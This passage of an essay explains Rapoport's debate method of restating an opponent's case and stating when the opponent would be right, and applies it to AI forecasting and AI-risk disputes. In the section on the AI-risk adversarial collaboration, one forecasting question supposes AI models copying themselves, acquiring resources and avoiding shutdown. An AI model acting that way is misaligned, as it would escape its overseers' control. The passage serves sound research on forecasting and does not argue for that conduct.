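# Rapoport's region of validity: stating the conditions under which your opponent is right

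## What Rapoport proposed and how Dennett changed it

The region of validity of a claim is the set of conditions under which the claim would be true or justified. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and peace researcher, proposed it as a tool for debaters in his 1960 book *Fights, Games, and Debates*. He wanted debaters to restate the opponent's case in a way the opponent accepts as fair, then say under what conditions the opponent would be right, and only then present their own case. Many readers know Rapoport's name only from "Rapoport's rules", a four-step list that the philosopher Daniel Dennett published in 2013. Dennett's list includes the restatement but not the region of validity.

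Rapoport was born in Russia in 1911 and came to Chicago as a boy. He trained as a concert pianist in Vienna before taking a doctorate in mathematics in 1941. Kopelman writes in *Tit for Tat and Beyond* that Rapoport was posted to Alaska during the war, where he served as a liaison officer between the American and Soviet air forces and gave instructions in Russian from a control tower. From 1955 he studied war and conflict at the University of Michigan. He later became famous for tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In 1970, at odds with American policy in Vietnam, he left for Canada.

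Rapoport was a specialist in game theory, the mathematics of rational choice where interests conflict, and he came to write about debate through a flaw he saw in strategic reasoning. In *Three Modes of Conflict*, a lecture he gave in Hiroshima, Rapoport (1978) explained the flaw using the example of disarmament. If the Soviet Union disarms, the United States does better by staying armed, since it has the other side at its mercy. If the Soviet Union does not disarm, it would be a disaster for the United States to disarm alone. Staying armed therefore looks rational whatever the other side does, and Soviet planners can reason the same way. Yet the two countries would be at least as safe if both disarmed, and they would save the cost of the weapons. More skill at strategy does not solve this problem. Rapoport concluded that anyone who follows game theory past the simplest contests, where one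 side's gain is the other's loss, runs into questions of communication, psychology and even ethics.

### Fights, games and debates

Rapoport sorted conflicts into fights, games and debates, according to what the parties are trying to do to each other. In a fight, the aim is to harm the opponent or drive the opponent away. Rapoport's 1961 paper *Three Modes of Conflict* describes the opponent in a fight as "just a noxious stimulus", and each attack provokes the next without anyone planning it. An arms race driven by mutual fear is a fight in this sense. The meteorologist Lewis Richardson had modelled such races with equations in which each side's weapons stimulate the growth of the other's, and he remarked that the equations show only what can happen if people do not think. In a game, such as chess or poker, by contrast, each party thinks about how to outwit the other. In a debate, the aim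 is to convince the opponent, which means changing the way the opponent thinks.

Rapoport used the word "debate" more narrowly than most people do, to mean an exchange in which the arguments are addressed to the opponent. Two attorneys in court are not debating in his sense, because each is addressing the judge or the jury and neither expects to persuade the other. Party leaders in parliament address the electorate, and propaganda goes mostly to people who already believe it. On this definition, a televised contest between candidates is closer to a game, however many arguments they use. Rapoport's method depends on this restriction because it makes the opponent the judge of the restatement, and there is little reason to seek the opponent's approval when somebody else decides who wins.

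### Why two kinds of persuasion fail between opponents

In a chapter called "Ways of Persuasion", Rapoport described three methods of changing people's minds. Each resembles a school of psychology, and he named them after Ivan Pavlov, Sigmund Freud and Carl Rogers.

The Pavlovian method treats beliefs as habits. The persuader rewards wanted beliefs and punishes unwanted ones until the habits change. This works for drilling simple skills, and Rapoport thought "brainwashing" was only another name for such training. But the persuader must have complete control over the rewards and punishments, and an opponent is unlikely to submit to that outside a prison.

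In the Freudian method, the persuader tries to weaken a belief by showing the other person the hidden motive behind it. Rapoport admitted to doing something like this with his students, who sometimes stopped resisting a new idea when he traced their resistance to an earlier experience that had misled them. But an opponent doesn't trust the persuader the way a student trusts a teacher or a patient trusts an analyst, and can explain away the persuader's beliefs in return. Marxists told liberal intellectuals that their ideals were a cover for class interest, while anti-Communists explained away Communist convictions in Freudian terms. Neither diagnosis seems likely to have converted the person who received it.

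That leaves Rogers, an American psychologist who had built a therapy on giving the client no advice, interpretation, praise or blame. S. I. Hayakawa, a semanticist interested in how language produces cooperation or conflict, described its effects in *New Techniques of Agreement* (1950). Clients who met with criticism usually defended their attitudes, while those who felt that the therapist fully understood them became free to examine their attitudes and after a while began to ask themselves why they felt as they did. Hayakawa concluded that people change their own attitudes, and that the most anyone else can do is create the conditions for it.

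Rapoport adopted the central idea that people defend themselves against what threatens them, so a persuader has to remove the threat before any argument can work. But therapy is very different from the Cold War. A client comes to the therapist wanting help, and the therapist has no rival position to defend. Hayakawa's evidence was about therapy clients, so it gives a reason to try the method on opponents but doesn't show that it works on them.

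### Three principles, two of them Rapoport's own

Rapoport turned this into three principles, each with its own chapter in *Fights, Games, and Debates*. The University of Michigan Press's contents list has them as chapters XVIII to XX: "The Assurance of Understanding", "The Region of Validity" and "The Assumption of Similarity". Going by the page numbers listed there, the assurance of understanding takes up three pages and the region of validity fourteen.

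The chapter may be short partly because Rapoport had borrowed its contents, as he openly said. He took the restatement from Rogers and listening by example from Hayakawa, who proposed that Americans listen to the Russians long enough and earnestly enough that the Russians might begin to imitate them. According to Kopelman, Rapoport discovered Hayakawa's work during the war, when he found a copy of *Language in Action* in Alaska among the things an infantry brigade had left behind, and the two men went on to collaborate for more than twenty years. One side can follow Hayakawa's proposal without the other's consent and hope that the habit spreads, but Rogers's restatement needs the opponent's answer.

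The region of validity was Rapoport's own addition. He held that practically every opinion, even an absurd one, is justified under some conditions, and that a debater should find and state those conditions. If someone says that white is black, for example, one can reply that this is true in a photographic negative. Rapoport wanted debaters to begin with the cases in which the opponent is right, instead of looking for errors as they ordinarily do. This concedes less than it may seem to, because stating where a claim holds also implies that it may fail everywhere else.

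The assumption of similarity, the other principle Rapoport put forward as his own, concerns how debaters see their opponents. People in a conflict tend to find the opponent more stupid, rigid, dishonest or ruthless than themselves. Rapoport asked them to look within themselves for the faults they see in the opponent, and to look in the opponent for the intelligence, honesty and conscience they credit to themselves. He added that they have to carry the assumption of a similar mind all the way.

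In his lecture, Rapoport explained arms races with a story that also shows what the assumption of similarity would change. After their common war against Persia, Athens and Sparta each armed out of fear of the other. Each saw its own preparations as defence and the other's as proof of hostile intent. An Athenian who assumed similarity would have asked whether the Spartans were arming for the same reason, though the answer might still have been no. Rapoport noticed that professionals resist asking this question because they think it is incompetent to assume the enemy is like oneself.

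In *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), a contributor to the same issue of *Management Science* accepted Rapoport's principles for conflicts among individuals, wherever Rapoport's basic assumptions apply, but complained of a wide gap between his precepts and his practice. The contributor cited as evidence Rapoport's comments on the contributor's own paper.

### The order of a Rapoport debate

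Rapoport called a debate on these lines an ethical debate, and by the end of the 1960s other writers were calling it a Rapoport debate. Rapoport gave the order of proceedings in the Hiroshima lecture:

1. One debater states the opponent's case. The opponent then answers a question: has the debater presented your side well? If the answer is no, the debater tries again, and keeps trying until the opponent says yes.
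2. The same debater states the conditions under which the opponent's point of view would be justified.
3. Only now may that debater present a case of their own. The other debater is under the same obligations.

He set great store by the "yes". Many conflicts go nowhere, he thought, because neither side can bring itself to say yes to anything the other says. Under this rule the opponent must eventually say it, since the arguments on offer are the opponent's own. (Nothing in the rule stops an opponent from saying no for ever in order to block the debate. Rapoport seems to have assumed that both sides want the debate to go ahead.)

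Once a debater has granted that the opponent would be right under certain conditions, much of the remaining argument is about whether those conditions hold, which people can often check. For example, a supporter of disarmament can grant an opponent that it is too dangerous if the other country can hide its weapons, and the two can then argue about what inspectors would find. Rapoport expected the procedure to push disputes toward questions of fact, though he did not expect every dispute to come down to them. He thought it much easier to agree on facts than on feelings about what is just.

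The assumption of similarity is not a step in the procedure, and it is hard to see how it could be, since an opponent can judge a restatement but cannot inspect the debater's attitude. Richard Young, Alton Becker and Kenneth Pike, whose 1970 textbook brought Rapoport's principles into American writing classes, also did not make it a step. They based two phases of a written argument on the restatement and the region of validity, and treated similarity as an attitude for the writer to hold throughout.

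*Fights, Games, and Debates* closes with a demonstration, an imagined debate between an advocate of American ideology and an advocate of the ideology the Soviets professed. Rapoport gave each advocate the best features of their doctrine to defend. "The Case for Collectivism" and then "The Case for Individualism" each run more than twenty pages. The concluding remarks fill about two pages, which leaves little room for a verdict. He repeated the exercise at the end of his next book on the theme, *Strategy and Conscience*.

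This demonstration of the method is incomplete because Rapoport wrote for both sides, so there was no convinced Soviet Marxist to hear the case for collectivism and tell him to try again. He produced something closer to a pair of steelmen. A steelman is the strongest version of a position that a critic can construct, whether or not the people who hold it would accept it. Rapoport had once thought that the real dispute was ideological, but by 1978 he believed that the rulers of both countries cared more about a global game of strategy.

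### Dennett's four rules

In *Intuition Pumps And Other Tools for Thinking*, Dennett (2013) was worried about caricature, a smaller problem than the Cold War. A critic who enjoys hunting for contradictions in someone's work settles on an uncharitable reading because it is easy to attack, and wastes everyone's time. The best antidote Dennett knew was a list of rules he credited to Rapoport. The table compares this list with Rapoport's own principles and procedure.

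| Rapoport | Dennett |
|---|---|
| State the opponent's case until the opponent accepts it as fair. | Rule 1: re-express the target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." |
| Give the region of validity: the conditions under which the opponent would be right. | No equivalent. The nearest is rule 2: list any points of agreement, especially those that are not widely shared. |
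| Assume similarity: look for the opponent's faults in yourself and for your virtues in the opponent. | No equivalent. |
| No equivalent step. | Rule 3: mention anything you have learned from the target. |
| Present your own case only after restating the opponent's and giving its region of validity. | Rule 4: only then say a word of rebuttal or criticism. |

The RationalWiki article *Rapoport's Rules* reproduces a footnote in which Dennett explained that he had worded the rules himself, from memory of letters he had exchanged with Rapoport many years earlier and had apparently lost. Samuel Ruth had since pointed him to the 1960 book and the 1961 paper. Dennett acknowledged that Rapoport credited the restatement to Rogers, said the sources contained "variations on the rest of the rules", and called his own version "somewhat more portable and versatile".

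The word "variations" overstates how closely Dennett's rules follow Rapoport's. A point of agreement is something both parties already believe, whereas a debater can give the region of validity of a claim while believing that the claim is false. Rule 3 has a partial forerunner in Rapoport's 1961 remark that people who are really ready to listen are ready to re-examine their own outlook, but he never made reporting the result a step in the debate. Dennett therefore best preserved the rule that Rapoport had borrowed, and left out the two principles that Rapoport put forward as his own. Without the letters, nobody can say whether Dennett forgot them or whether Rapoport described the method differently in private.

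Dennett also changed the setting. He headed his list "How to compose a successful critical commentary", and a commentary has readers besides its target. The writer follows the rules without the target owing anything in return. Dennett did expect the target to listen better to criticism after such a display of understanding. But he also confessed to the "sheer joy" of roasting targets who did not deserve the courtesy, and he recommended looking for a defensible reading partly because, when the search fails, the resulting criticism can be more devastating than an angry attack. Rapoport, by contrast, wanted to change the opponent's mind and was willing to risk having his own changed.

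The name "Rapoport's Rules" now refers to Dennett's list. The Marginalian (2014), a literary website, presented the list as rules that Rapoport had formulated decades before. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The Ethics of Argument (with special reference to the Rapoport Rules)*, takes the rules to require stating the argument charitably, emphasising what one accepts in it and saying what one has learned from it. He does not mention stating the conditions under which the argument is right. He sees a reasonable argument for a presumption in favour of the rules in academic circles, judicial opinions and legal briefs. But lawyers write briefs to persuade a judge, and Rapoport gave opposing attorneys as an example of people who are not having a debate.

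## How to restate the opponent's case and check that you have

Under Rapoport's rule, a restatement succeeds when the opponent accepts it as fair. The speaker can't judge this alone, because people who have misunderstood an argument usually think they understand it. Rapoport therefore told his Hiroshima audience that the test is whether the opponent feels completely understood.

He specified little beyond the question to the opponent and the duty to keep trying. A debater can fill in the rest like this:

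1. State what the opponent claims, the opponent's reasons and how sure the opponent is. Use your own words, because people will accept their own sentences read back to them whether or not you have understood them.
2. Leave out your objections, including any that hide in words like "supposedly".
3. Ask the opponent whether the restatement is fair. If it isn't, find out what is wrong or missing, correct it and ask again.

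Besides the first "yes", Rapoport expected each side to learn the other's position as the other sees it, and to get some idea of how it feels to hold it. He thought that people who feel understood also gain some respect for the opponent. The understanding more or less follows from obeying the rule, as long as the debater doesn't just parrot the opponent's words. His claims about respect and the effect of the "yes" are predictions about how people react, and he offered no evidence for them in the lecture.

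Dennett gave such a "yes" to David Chalmers, another philosopher of consciousness. Chalmers thinks that a complete physical account of the brain would leave conscious experience unexplained, and Dennett thought it would leave nothing unexplained. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, quotes Dennett conceding that Chalmers had put the arguments for Dennett's side "as well and as carefully as anybody ever has". Dennett added that he could not have done better himself, and then asked why Chalmers still clung to the opposite view. The concession didn't settle the dispute, but Dennett could no longer explain the disagreement by supposing that Chalmers had missed the arguments.

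### When the opponent is absent

Writers can rarely check a restatement with the opponent in person. The best substitute is to send a draft, as Dennett did with the philosopher Robert Kane, whose account of free will he rejected. The opponent can then correct the restatement before anyone else reads it. If the opponent is dead or doesn't answer, the writer can quote the sentences that state the main claim, so that readers can compare them with the restatement. This is a weaker check, since the writer chooses what to quote. Someone else who holds the view may be willing to read the draft instead.

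A group whose members disagree cannot give a single answer about whether a restatement is accurate. If a writer reports what "vegans" or "AI safety people" think, any of them can fairly reply that they don't think that. It is better to restate the case made by one person or document and name the source.

Readers can sometimes tell from the references that a writer has skipped the restatement. Muehlhauser compared two papers that took opposite sides on whether consciousness requires a cortex. Each treated the question as settled, and their passages on it shared no sources. Someone who read only one would hardly have known there was another side.

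### Restatement, the ideological Turing test and the steelman

People often confuse restatement with two other ways of stating an opposing view, the ideological Turing test and the steelman. In the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan named in a 2011 blog post, a person tries to pass as a believer in a view they reject, much as a machine in Alan Turing's original test tries to pass as human. A steelman doesn't require any believer's approval.

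| Standard | Who judges | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The opponent | The opponent accepts it as a fair account of their own case. |
| Ideological Turing test | Judges, ideally people who hold the view | The judges cannot tell the writer from a real believer. |
| Steelman | The critic | The critic cannot make the argument any stronger. |

Suppose a woman says she eats meat because she enjoys it and people always have. A vegan critic finds these reasons weak and substitutes the argument that supermarkets order in bulk, so one shopper's choices almost never change how many animals farmers raise. Even if this is the strongest argument available, it fails as a restatement because the woman will say it isn't her reason. It would probably fail the ideological Turing test too, because few meat eaters argue this way, and other meat eaters would suspect that an outsider had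 written it.

Passing the ideological Turing test also doesn't guarantee that you can restate your opponent's case. A good mimic might pass for a typical meat eater while getting this particular woman's reasons wrong.

### Whether to improve the opponent's argument

Critics of steelmanning object that it misreports what people think. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, points out that writers sometimes confuse Dennett's first rule with steelmanning, although the rule requires only a clear and fair statement. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call an improved version of someone's argument an "iron man". As Younis explains their view, an iron man distorts what a person said, as a straw man does, but makes the argument stronger instead of weaker.

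Rob Bensinger objects to steelmanning as a habit in ordinary argument. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (ITT stands for ideological Turing test), he treats what a person believes as a question of fact. He argues that a critic who replaces the belief with a better one changes the subject and makes the original mistake harder to notice. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who complained that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who thinks steelmanning is useful when someone has met an idea only in a garbled popular form and should imagine what a competent defender would say before dismissing it.

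Bensinger also distrusts the word "charity", because people use it both for being friendly and for describing a view accurately. A commenter on Bensinger's post gave an example of what receiving too much charity can be like. Alice says that it is raining. Bob, trying to be charitable, wonders whether she means some sort of precipitation, possibly from the sky, and gets further from her meaning with each attempt.

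The case for steelmanning is that people often argue to find out what is true, and then a stronger argument matters more than an accurate report of a weak one. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024) defends this with an analogy to programming. When a colleague suggests a flawed improvement to some code, a programmer fixes the suggestion and uses it. Similarly, if a faulty criticism can be repaired to expose a real weakness, it would be foolish to rebut only the faulty version. The author admits they could not pass an ideological Turing test for Islam or extrasensory perception, and does not think learning to do so is worth the time.

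The author also would not want critics to have to pass such a test before criticising, since that would make it harder to point out flaws. The same objection applies to Rapoport's rule, which also delays criticism. Someone who has spotted an arithmetical error should just say so. But the author will ask people to repeat an argument in their own words if they keep attacking a straw man.

Another commenter on Bensinger's post described spending over an hour defending compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes fix everything they do. The other person, who was religious, revealed only at the end that they accepted something similar, that humans have free will although God knows the future perfectly. They had been objecting largely to the commenter's wording. The commenter thought a quicker steelman would have uncovered the common ground. A restatement might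 well have done the same, because the other person would have had to separate the idea from its wording to state compatibilism to the commenter's satisfaction.

A debater can both restate the opponent's reason and offer a better one, as long as the opponent knows which is which. Once the opponent has accepted the restatement, the debater can say, "I don't accept your reason, but here is a better one for the same conclusion." Yudkowsky suggests something close to this, and warns that the opponent may reject the new reason because a later step in the argument depends on the original.

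### How well people state the other side's reasons

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned Caplan's idea into an experiment. They recruited 600 people online, 100 from each side of three disputes in Britain: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing which side had written them. An imitation passed if people on the side being imitated agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons their own side had written.

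About 71% of the imitations passed on veganism, 65% on Brexit and 54% on vaccines. Brand and colleagues read this as evidence that people on both sides understand each other well. But the pass mark for veganism was low. Non-vegans rated reasons written by other non-vegans only 4.49 on average, and the researchers rounded this to set the pass mark at 4, "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan's imitation could therefore pass without a single non-vegan agreeing with it. When the researchers counted only "agree" and "strongly agree" as a pass, the vegans' success rate fell from 71% to 32%. Non-vegans barely agreed with one another's reasons, which also shows the difficulty of restating a whole group's view.

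Unlike Caplan's judges, the raters weren't trying to spot impostors. They also saw edited versions, because the researchers had put every reason into the first person and removed the insults. One writer had called opponents of vaccination "idiots" who expect to become magnetic, but raters saw only a calm statement of the belief. Some opponents might share the reason given in the original, but hardly anyone would have accepted the original as a fair account of their own case.

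People who passed thought better of their opponents, but the size of the difference depended on the pass mark. In the veganism dispute, 70% of those who passed by the stricter mark rejected the suggestion that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. By the looser mark, the figures were 58% and 56%. Brand and colleagues also predicted that people who often read about the issue or argued with the other side would do better, but found no evidence of it. This is a good reason to check your restatement with the opponent, even if you have argued with such people for years.

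### What onlookers think of a fair restatement

Younis tested whether restating an opponent fairly makes a good impression on an audience. In each of three experiments, 200 people read six short exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restated A's arguments accurately, distorted them or ignored them, and in all three versions gave the same argument for the other charity.

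On seven-point scales, readers rated B 0.39 points less trustworthy and 0.74 points less reasonable when B distorted A than when B restated A accurately. But B did no better by restating A accurately than by ignoring A. Those differences were 0.04 and 0.07 points, far too small to count as evidence of a benefit. The three versions also did not differ significantly in how persuasive readers found B or in which charity they said they would choose.

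These results don't refute Rapoport, because he expected the benefit to come from the opponent, and Younis tested onlookers. Speaker A was a fictional character who could not confirm or reject the restatement. In a pre-test, 81 readers gave the accurate restatements an average of only 4.88 out of 7 for accuracy, compared with 2.54 for the distortions. Speaker B also never answered A's arguments after restating them. Younis notes that in earlier research, speakers who raised opposing arguments and refuted them were more credible and persuasive than speakers who gave only their own side. The experiments therefore give a writer who wants to impress an audience good reason to avoid distortion, but little reason to expect extra credit for a restatement alone.

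### Restating two views about AI

Imagine that a group of forecasters predicts when AI will match the best human AI researchers, while a group of essayists argues about how AI will change society. It would be easy for a critic to report that the forecasters expect superintelligence to transform the world within two years, while the essayists think AI is mostly hype. Neither group would be likely to accept that. A fairer attempt might go like this:

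The forecasters argue that unless people deliberately slow its development, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive within two years, though it could take longer. Their main evidence is that AI is already speeding up research at the companies that build it.

> **The essayists:** AI is a transformative technology, and its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But how fast it changes society will depend more on people and organisations than on those capabilities. AI may automate AI research, though this need not lead to superintelligence. The gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks is widening.

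The forecast is mainly about when a capability will arrive, and the essay is mainly about what determines how quickly its effects follow. Both could be largely right. AI might match the best researchers within two years, while hospitals and courts take many more years to change how they work. The hostile summaries hid this by treating the forecast and the essay as answers to the same question.

The restatements also make it easier to see where the two positions probably conflict. Much of research is open-ended, so if AI remains weak at open-ended tasks, the forecast is probably wrong. By Rapoport's standard, both restatements are drafts until someone from each group reads theirs and agrees that it states their position accurately.

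### Asking a language model for the other side's case

A writer without an opponent to consult can ask an AI model to state the opposing view. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to pass the ideological Turing test by describing each side's views in a way that people on that side would recognise and endorse. This is close to Rapoport's standard. In the passage on politics in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a longer statement of how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic tells Claude to give "the best case for most viewpoints" on request. The passage does not add that people who hold the viewpoint should recognise the case as theirs, so Claude could follow it and still give a case they would disown.

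Anthropic also tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests, where the two requests in each pair approached a political topic from opposing sides. The test measured whether a model helped both sides equally well, for instance by giving their arguments similar depth and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

In Anthropic's test, another AI model graded each model's answers, except that Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own. The test did not ask Republicans whether they recognised the Republican case, or Democrats the Democratic one. A model could score well by writing equally polished steelmen for both sides, even if neither side recognised its own case. A writer who uses a model to draft a restatement therefore still needs to show the draft to somebody who holds the view.

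## How to find the conditions under which the opponent is right

Once the opponent has accepted the restatement, the debater has to say when the opponent would be right. If the disputed claim is H, the debater looks for a condition C under which they would grant H. The two sides then argue about C instead of H.

Suppose a shopkeeper opposes a plan to close the high street to cars. She may agree with the plan's supporters that the street is noisy and the pavements are too narrow. Dennett's second rule is to list agreements like these, but she could list a dozen without conceding anything about the closure. She makes a conditional concession on the closure itself when she says, "I would support closing the street if most of my customers came on foot." Someone could check that condition by recording how her customers arrive for a week.

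### Why a condition is easy to find and a good one is not

Rapoport thought that a debater can always find such a condition. For "white is black", he used the photographic negative, on which a white shirt comes out black. But a person who says that white is black is presumably talking about the colours of things, not of their images on film. Rapoport made the sentence true by changing its meaning, which anyone can do with any sentence.

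Another empty trick is to use the claim as its own condition: "You would be right that AI will replace researchers by 2028 if AI could do everything researchers do by 2028." So a debater can always find a condition, as Rapoport said, but not always one worth arguing about. If someone has added up a column of figures wrongly, the best condition available may be "if the figures had been different".

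It helps to know what kind of condition you have found. The shopkeeper could grant the claim "the council should close the high street to cars" under at least four kinds of condition.

| Kind | She would agree if... | What is left to argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "close" meant charging drivers a fee to enter. | What the supporters meant |
| Scope | the plan applied only on market days. | Whether the supporters want more than that |
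| Fact | most of her customers came on foot. | How her customers travel |
| Value | a quiet street mattered more than letting people drive to the door. | How much each of these matters |

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on discussions of AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly classifies each side's premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. The separate causal category is useful because a week of counting will show how customers travel now, but not whether closing the street would bring in more people on foot.

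Rapoport hoped for conditions of fact, but a condition of value is still worth stating if the disagreement really depends on it, because people then needn't collect traffic figures that would change nobody's mind. Conditions of meaning and scope mostly reveal misunderstandings. Stating them can end a dispute quickly if, for example, the supporters wanted the proposal to apply only on market days, but otherwise the disagreement remains.

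A useful condition passes four tests:

1. H keeps the meaning that the opponent gave it in the accepted restatement.
2. C might really hold. The opponent should find it plausible, even if the debater who offers it doesn't.
3. People can check C, or can at least agree on what would count as evidence for it.
4. The opponent agrees that H depends on C.

Debaters easily forget the last test. If the supporters want to close the street for cleaner air, they will want to close it even if every customer drives, so the count could change the shopkeeper's mind but not theirs.

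You can find a condition by taking the opponent's reasons as you restated them, supposing that the one you find hardest to believe is true, and asking whether you would then accept H. If you still wouldn't, you have another objection, and the condition has to deal with that one too. In 1992, Rebecca Stephens drew up 23 questions for writers based on Rogers's principles. The last two serve the same purpose: what would have to happen to eliminate the disagreement, and what are the chances that it will happen?

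Scientists sometimes find the conditions by experiment. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree work together on studies that bear on their dispute. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 41% of the participants gave a complicated answer when asked whether anyone had changed their mind. One of them said the studies had shown "when my collaborator's intuition holds and when mine" does, which gave each side a region of validity.

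### A worked example with probabilities

Few people are completely sure of their claims about the future, so it is often clearer to state the concession as a probability. For example, two forecasters, Anna and Ben, might disagree about the claim (H) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will exist by the end of 2028. Anna gives H a 60% chance and Ben gives it 10%.

When Ben restates Anna's case, he notices that he accepts most of it, but he doubts that laboratories will have enough computing power to run all the experiments that AI researchers could design. So he proposes C: "A shortage of computing power for experiments does not hold progress back." He would put H at 70% if C holds and at 5% if it doesn't. Anna says her figures are the same.

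Their overall forecasts now reveal how likely each of them thinks C is. Anyone's probability for H has to equal

P(H) = P(C) × P(H if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(H if not C).

For Anna, this gives 0.60 = 0.70 × P(C) + 0.05 × (1 − P(C)), so P(C) is 0.55 / 0.65, or about 85%. For Ben, it is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%. Their whole dispute is about C, because both would move to 70% if they learned that C was true and to 5% if they learned that it was false.

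They still have to make C precise enough to check. They might agree to look at whether laboratories get results much faster when AI does much more research with the same number of chips.

Suppose Ben had instead proposed the condition "investment in AI keeps growing". Both think this is 50% likely. The table compares the two conditions.

| Condition | Forecaster | Chance of C | Chance of H if C holds | Chance of H if C fails | Overall chance of H |
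|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage of computing power | Anna | 85% | 70% | 5% | 60% |
| No shortage of computing power | Ben | 8% | 70% | 5% | 10% |
| Investment keeps growing | Anna | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Investment keeps growing | Ben | 50% | 15% | 5% | 10% |

Anna and Ben agree about how likely investment is to grow, and that growth would make H three times as likely as no growth would. Yet Ben has conceded no region of validity, because he would still think Anna was probably wrong if investment grew. They also can't expect checking the condition to bring them closer. The gap between them would be 75 points if investment grew and 25 if it didn't, which averages out at the 50 points they started with.

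The formula also limits what a confident person can concede. Ben's 10% includes every way H could come true, so if he gives H a 70% chance under some condition, he can give that condition at most about a 14% chance. He can still state a condition under which Anna would be right, but the surer he is that she is wrong, the less likely he must think that condition is.

### Forecasters who looked for conditions about AI risk

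Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, tried something similar with real people in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023 they brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

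The project ran for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for events, mostly before 2030, that would change their forecasts. This is close to the order of a Rapoport debate, except that the researchers did not directly ask participants whether the other group had understood their arguments. The researchers judged the summaries good, but some participants said the other group was misunderstanding them.

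The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into a few dozen questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen, as in Anna and Ben's example.

The two groups barely converged. The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI, which they could have learned from the news.

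One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether, by the end of 2030, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair of participants, called Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If the answer was yes, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to only 0.22%, so they would disagree more. If it was no, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Weighting both outcomes by their likelihood, the researchers expected the answer to remove about 1.2 of the 22.7 points between them, or 5%.

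Blake, like Ben in his answer about investment, named no conditions under which Yael would be right. Other sceptics were more willing to change their forecasts, but not by much. A yes would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%. No event on the list would raise it above 1.5%, not even two separate incidents in which AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people.

The concerned group conceded more. Their median estimate would drop from 25% to 2% if researchers found a theoretical solution to alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and most people who had thought carefully about it agreed that it should work. That comes close to granting that the sceptics would be right under those conditions. But both groups agreed that such a solution had only a 5% chance by 2030.

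The sceptics could have conceded more without contradicting themselves. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can name a condition under which it would be 20%, as long as they give that condition no more than a 0.5% chance. The sceptics had little reason to look for one in this project, because the researchers ranked questions partly by how likely the event was. That makes sense for choosing which news to watch for, but in Rapoport's step the debater only has to state the conditions under which the opponent would be right, however unlikely the debater thinks they are.

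The groups came much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years, and about a range of severe harms as well as extinction. The concerned group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The sceptics accepted much of the worry over this longer period, so the dispute looks to a large extent like one about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

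The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, argues that no single question is likely to remove much of a large disagreement, because if there were such a question, people would already disagree less. This argument is persuasive when people can check the answer today, but weaker for questions about the future. Anna and Ben, for example, know exactly which question divides them, but they still have to wait for the answer.

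The researchers planned to work out how far each group would shift its views if the other group were right about how likely an event was. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), a journal article, later covered the study. Most of the questions run until 2030.

### A joint text by two opposing camps

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint text by contributors to two opposing works about the future of AI. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Much of the joint text describes what the two sides agree on, for example that nobody has solved alignment and that transparency about AI development is good.

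Two of its points are closer to regions of validity. *AI as Normal Technology* grants that "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do whatever human experts can, would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. *AI 2027* grants that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Together, these concessions move much of the dispute to whether strong AGI is coming soon. How much the first one concedes depends on the definition of "strong AGI". If the term meant AI powerful enough to transform the world, the condition would do little more than restate the disputed claim.

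### Putting the conditions in writing

Young, Becker and Pike wanted writers to give the region of validity of their own position as well as the opponent's. Their textbook divides a written argument into four phases:

1. Introduce the problem and show that you understand the opponent's position.
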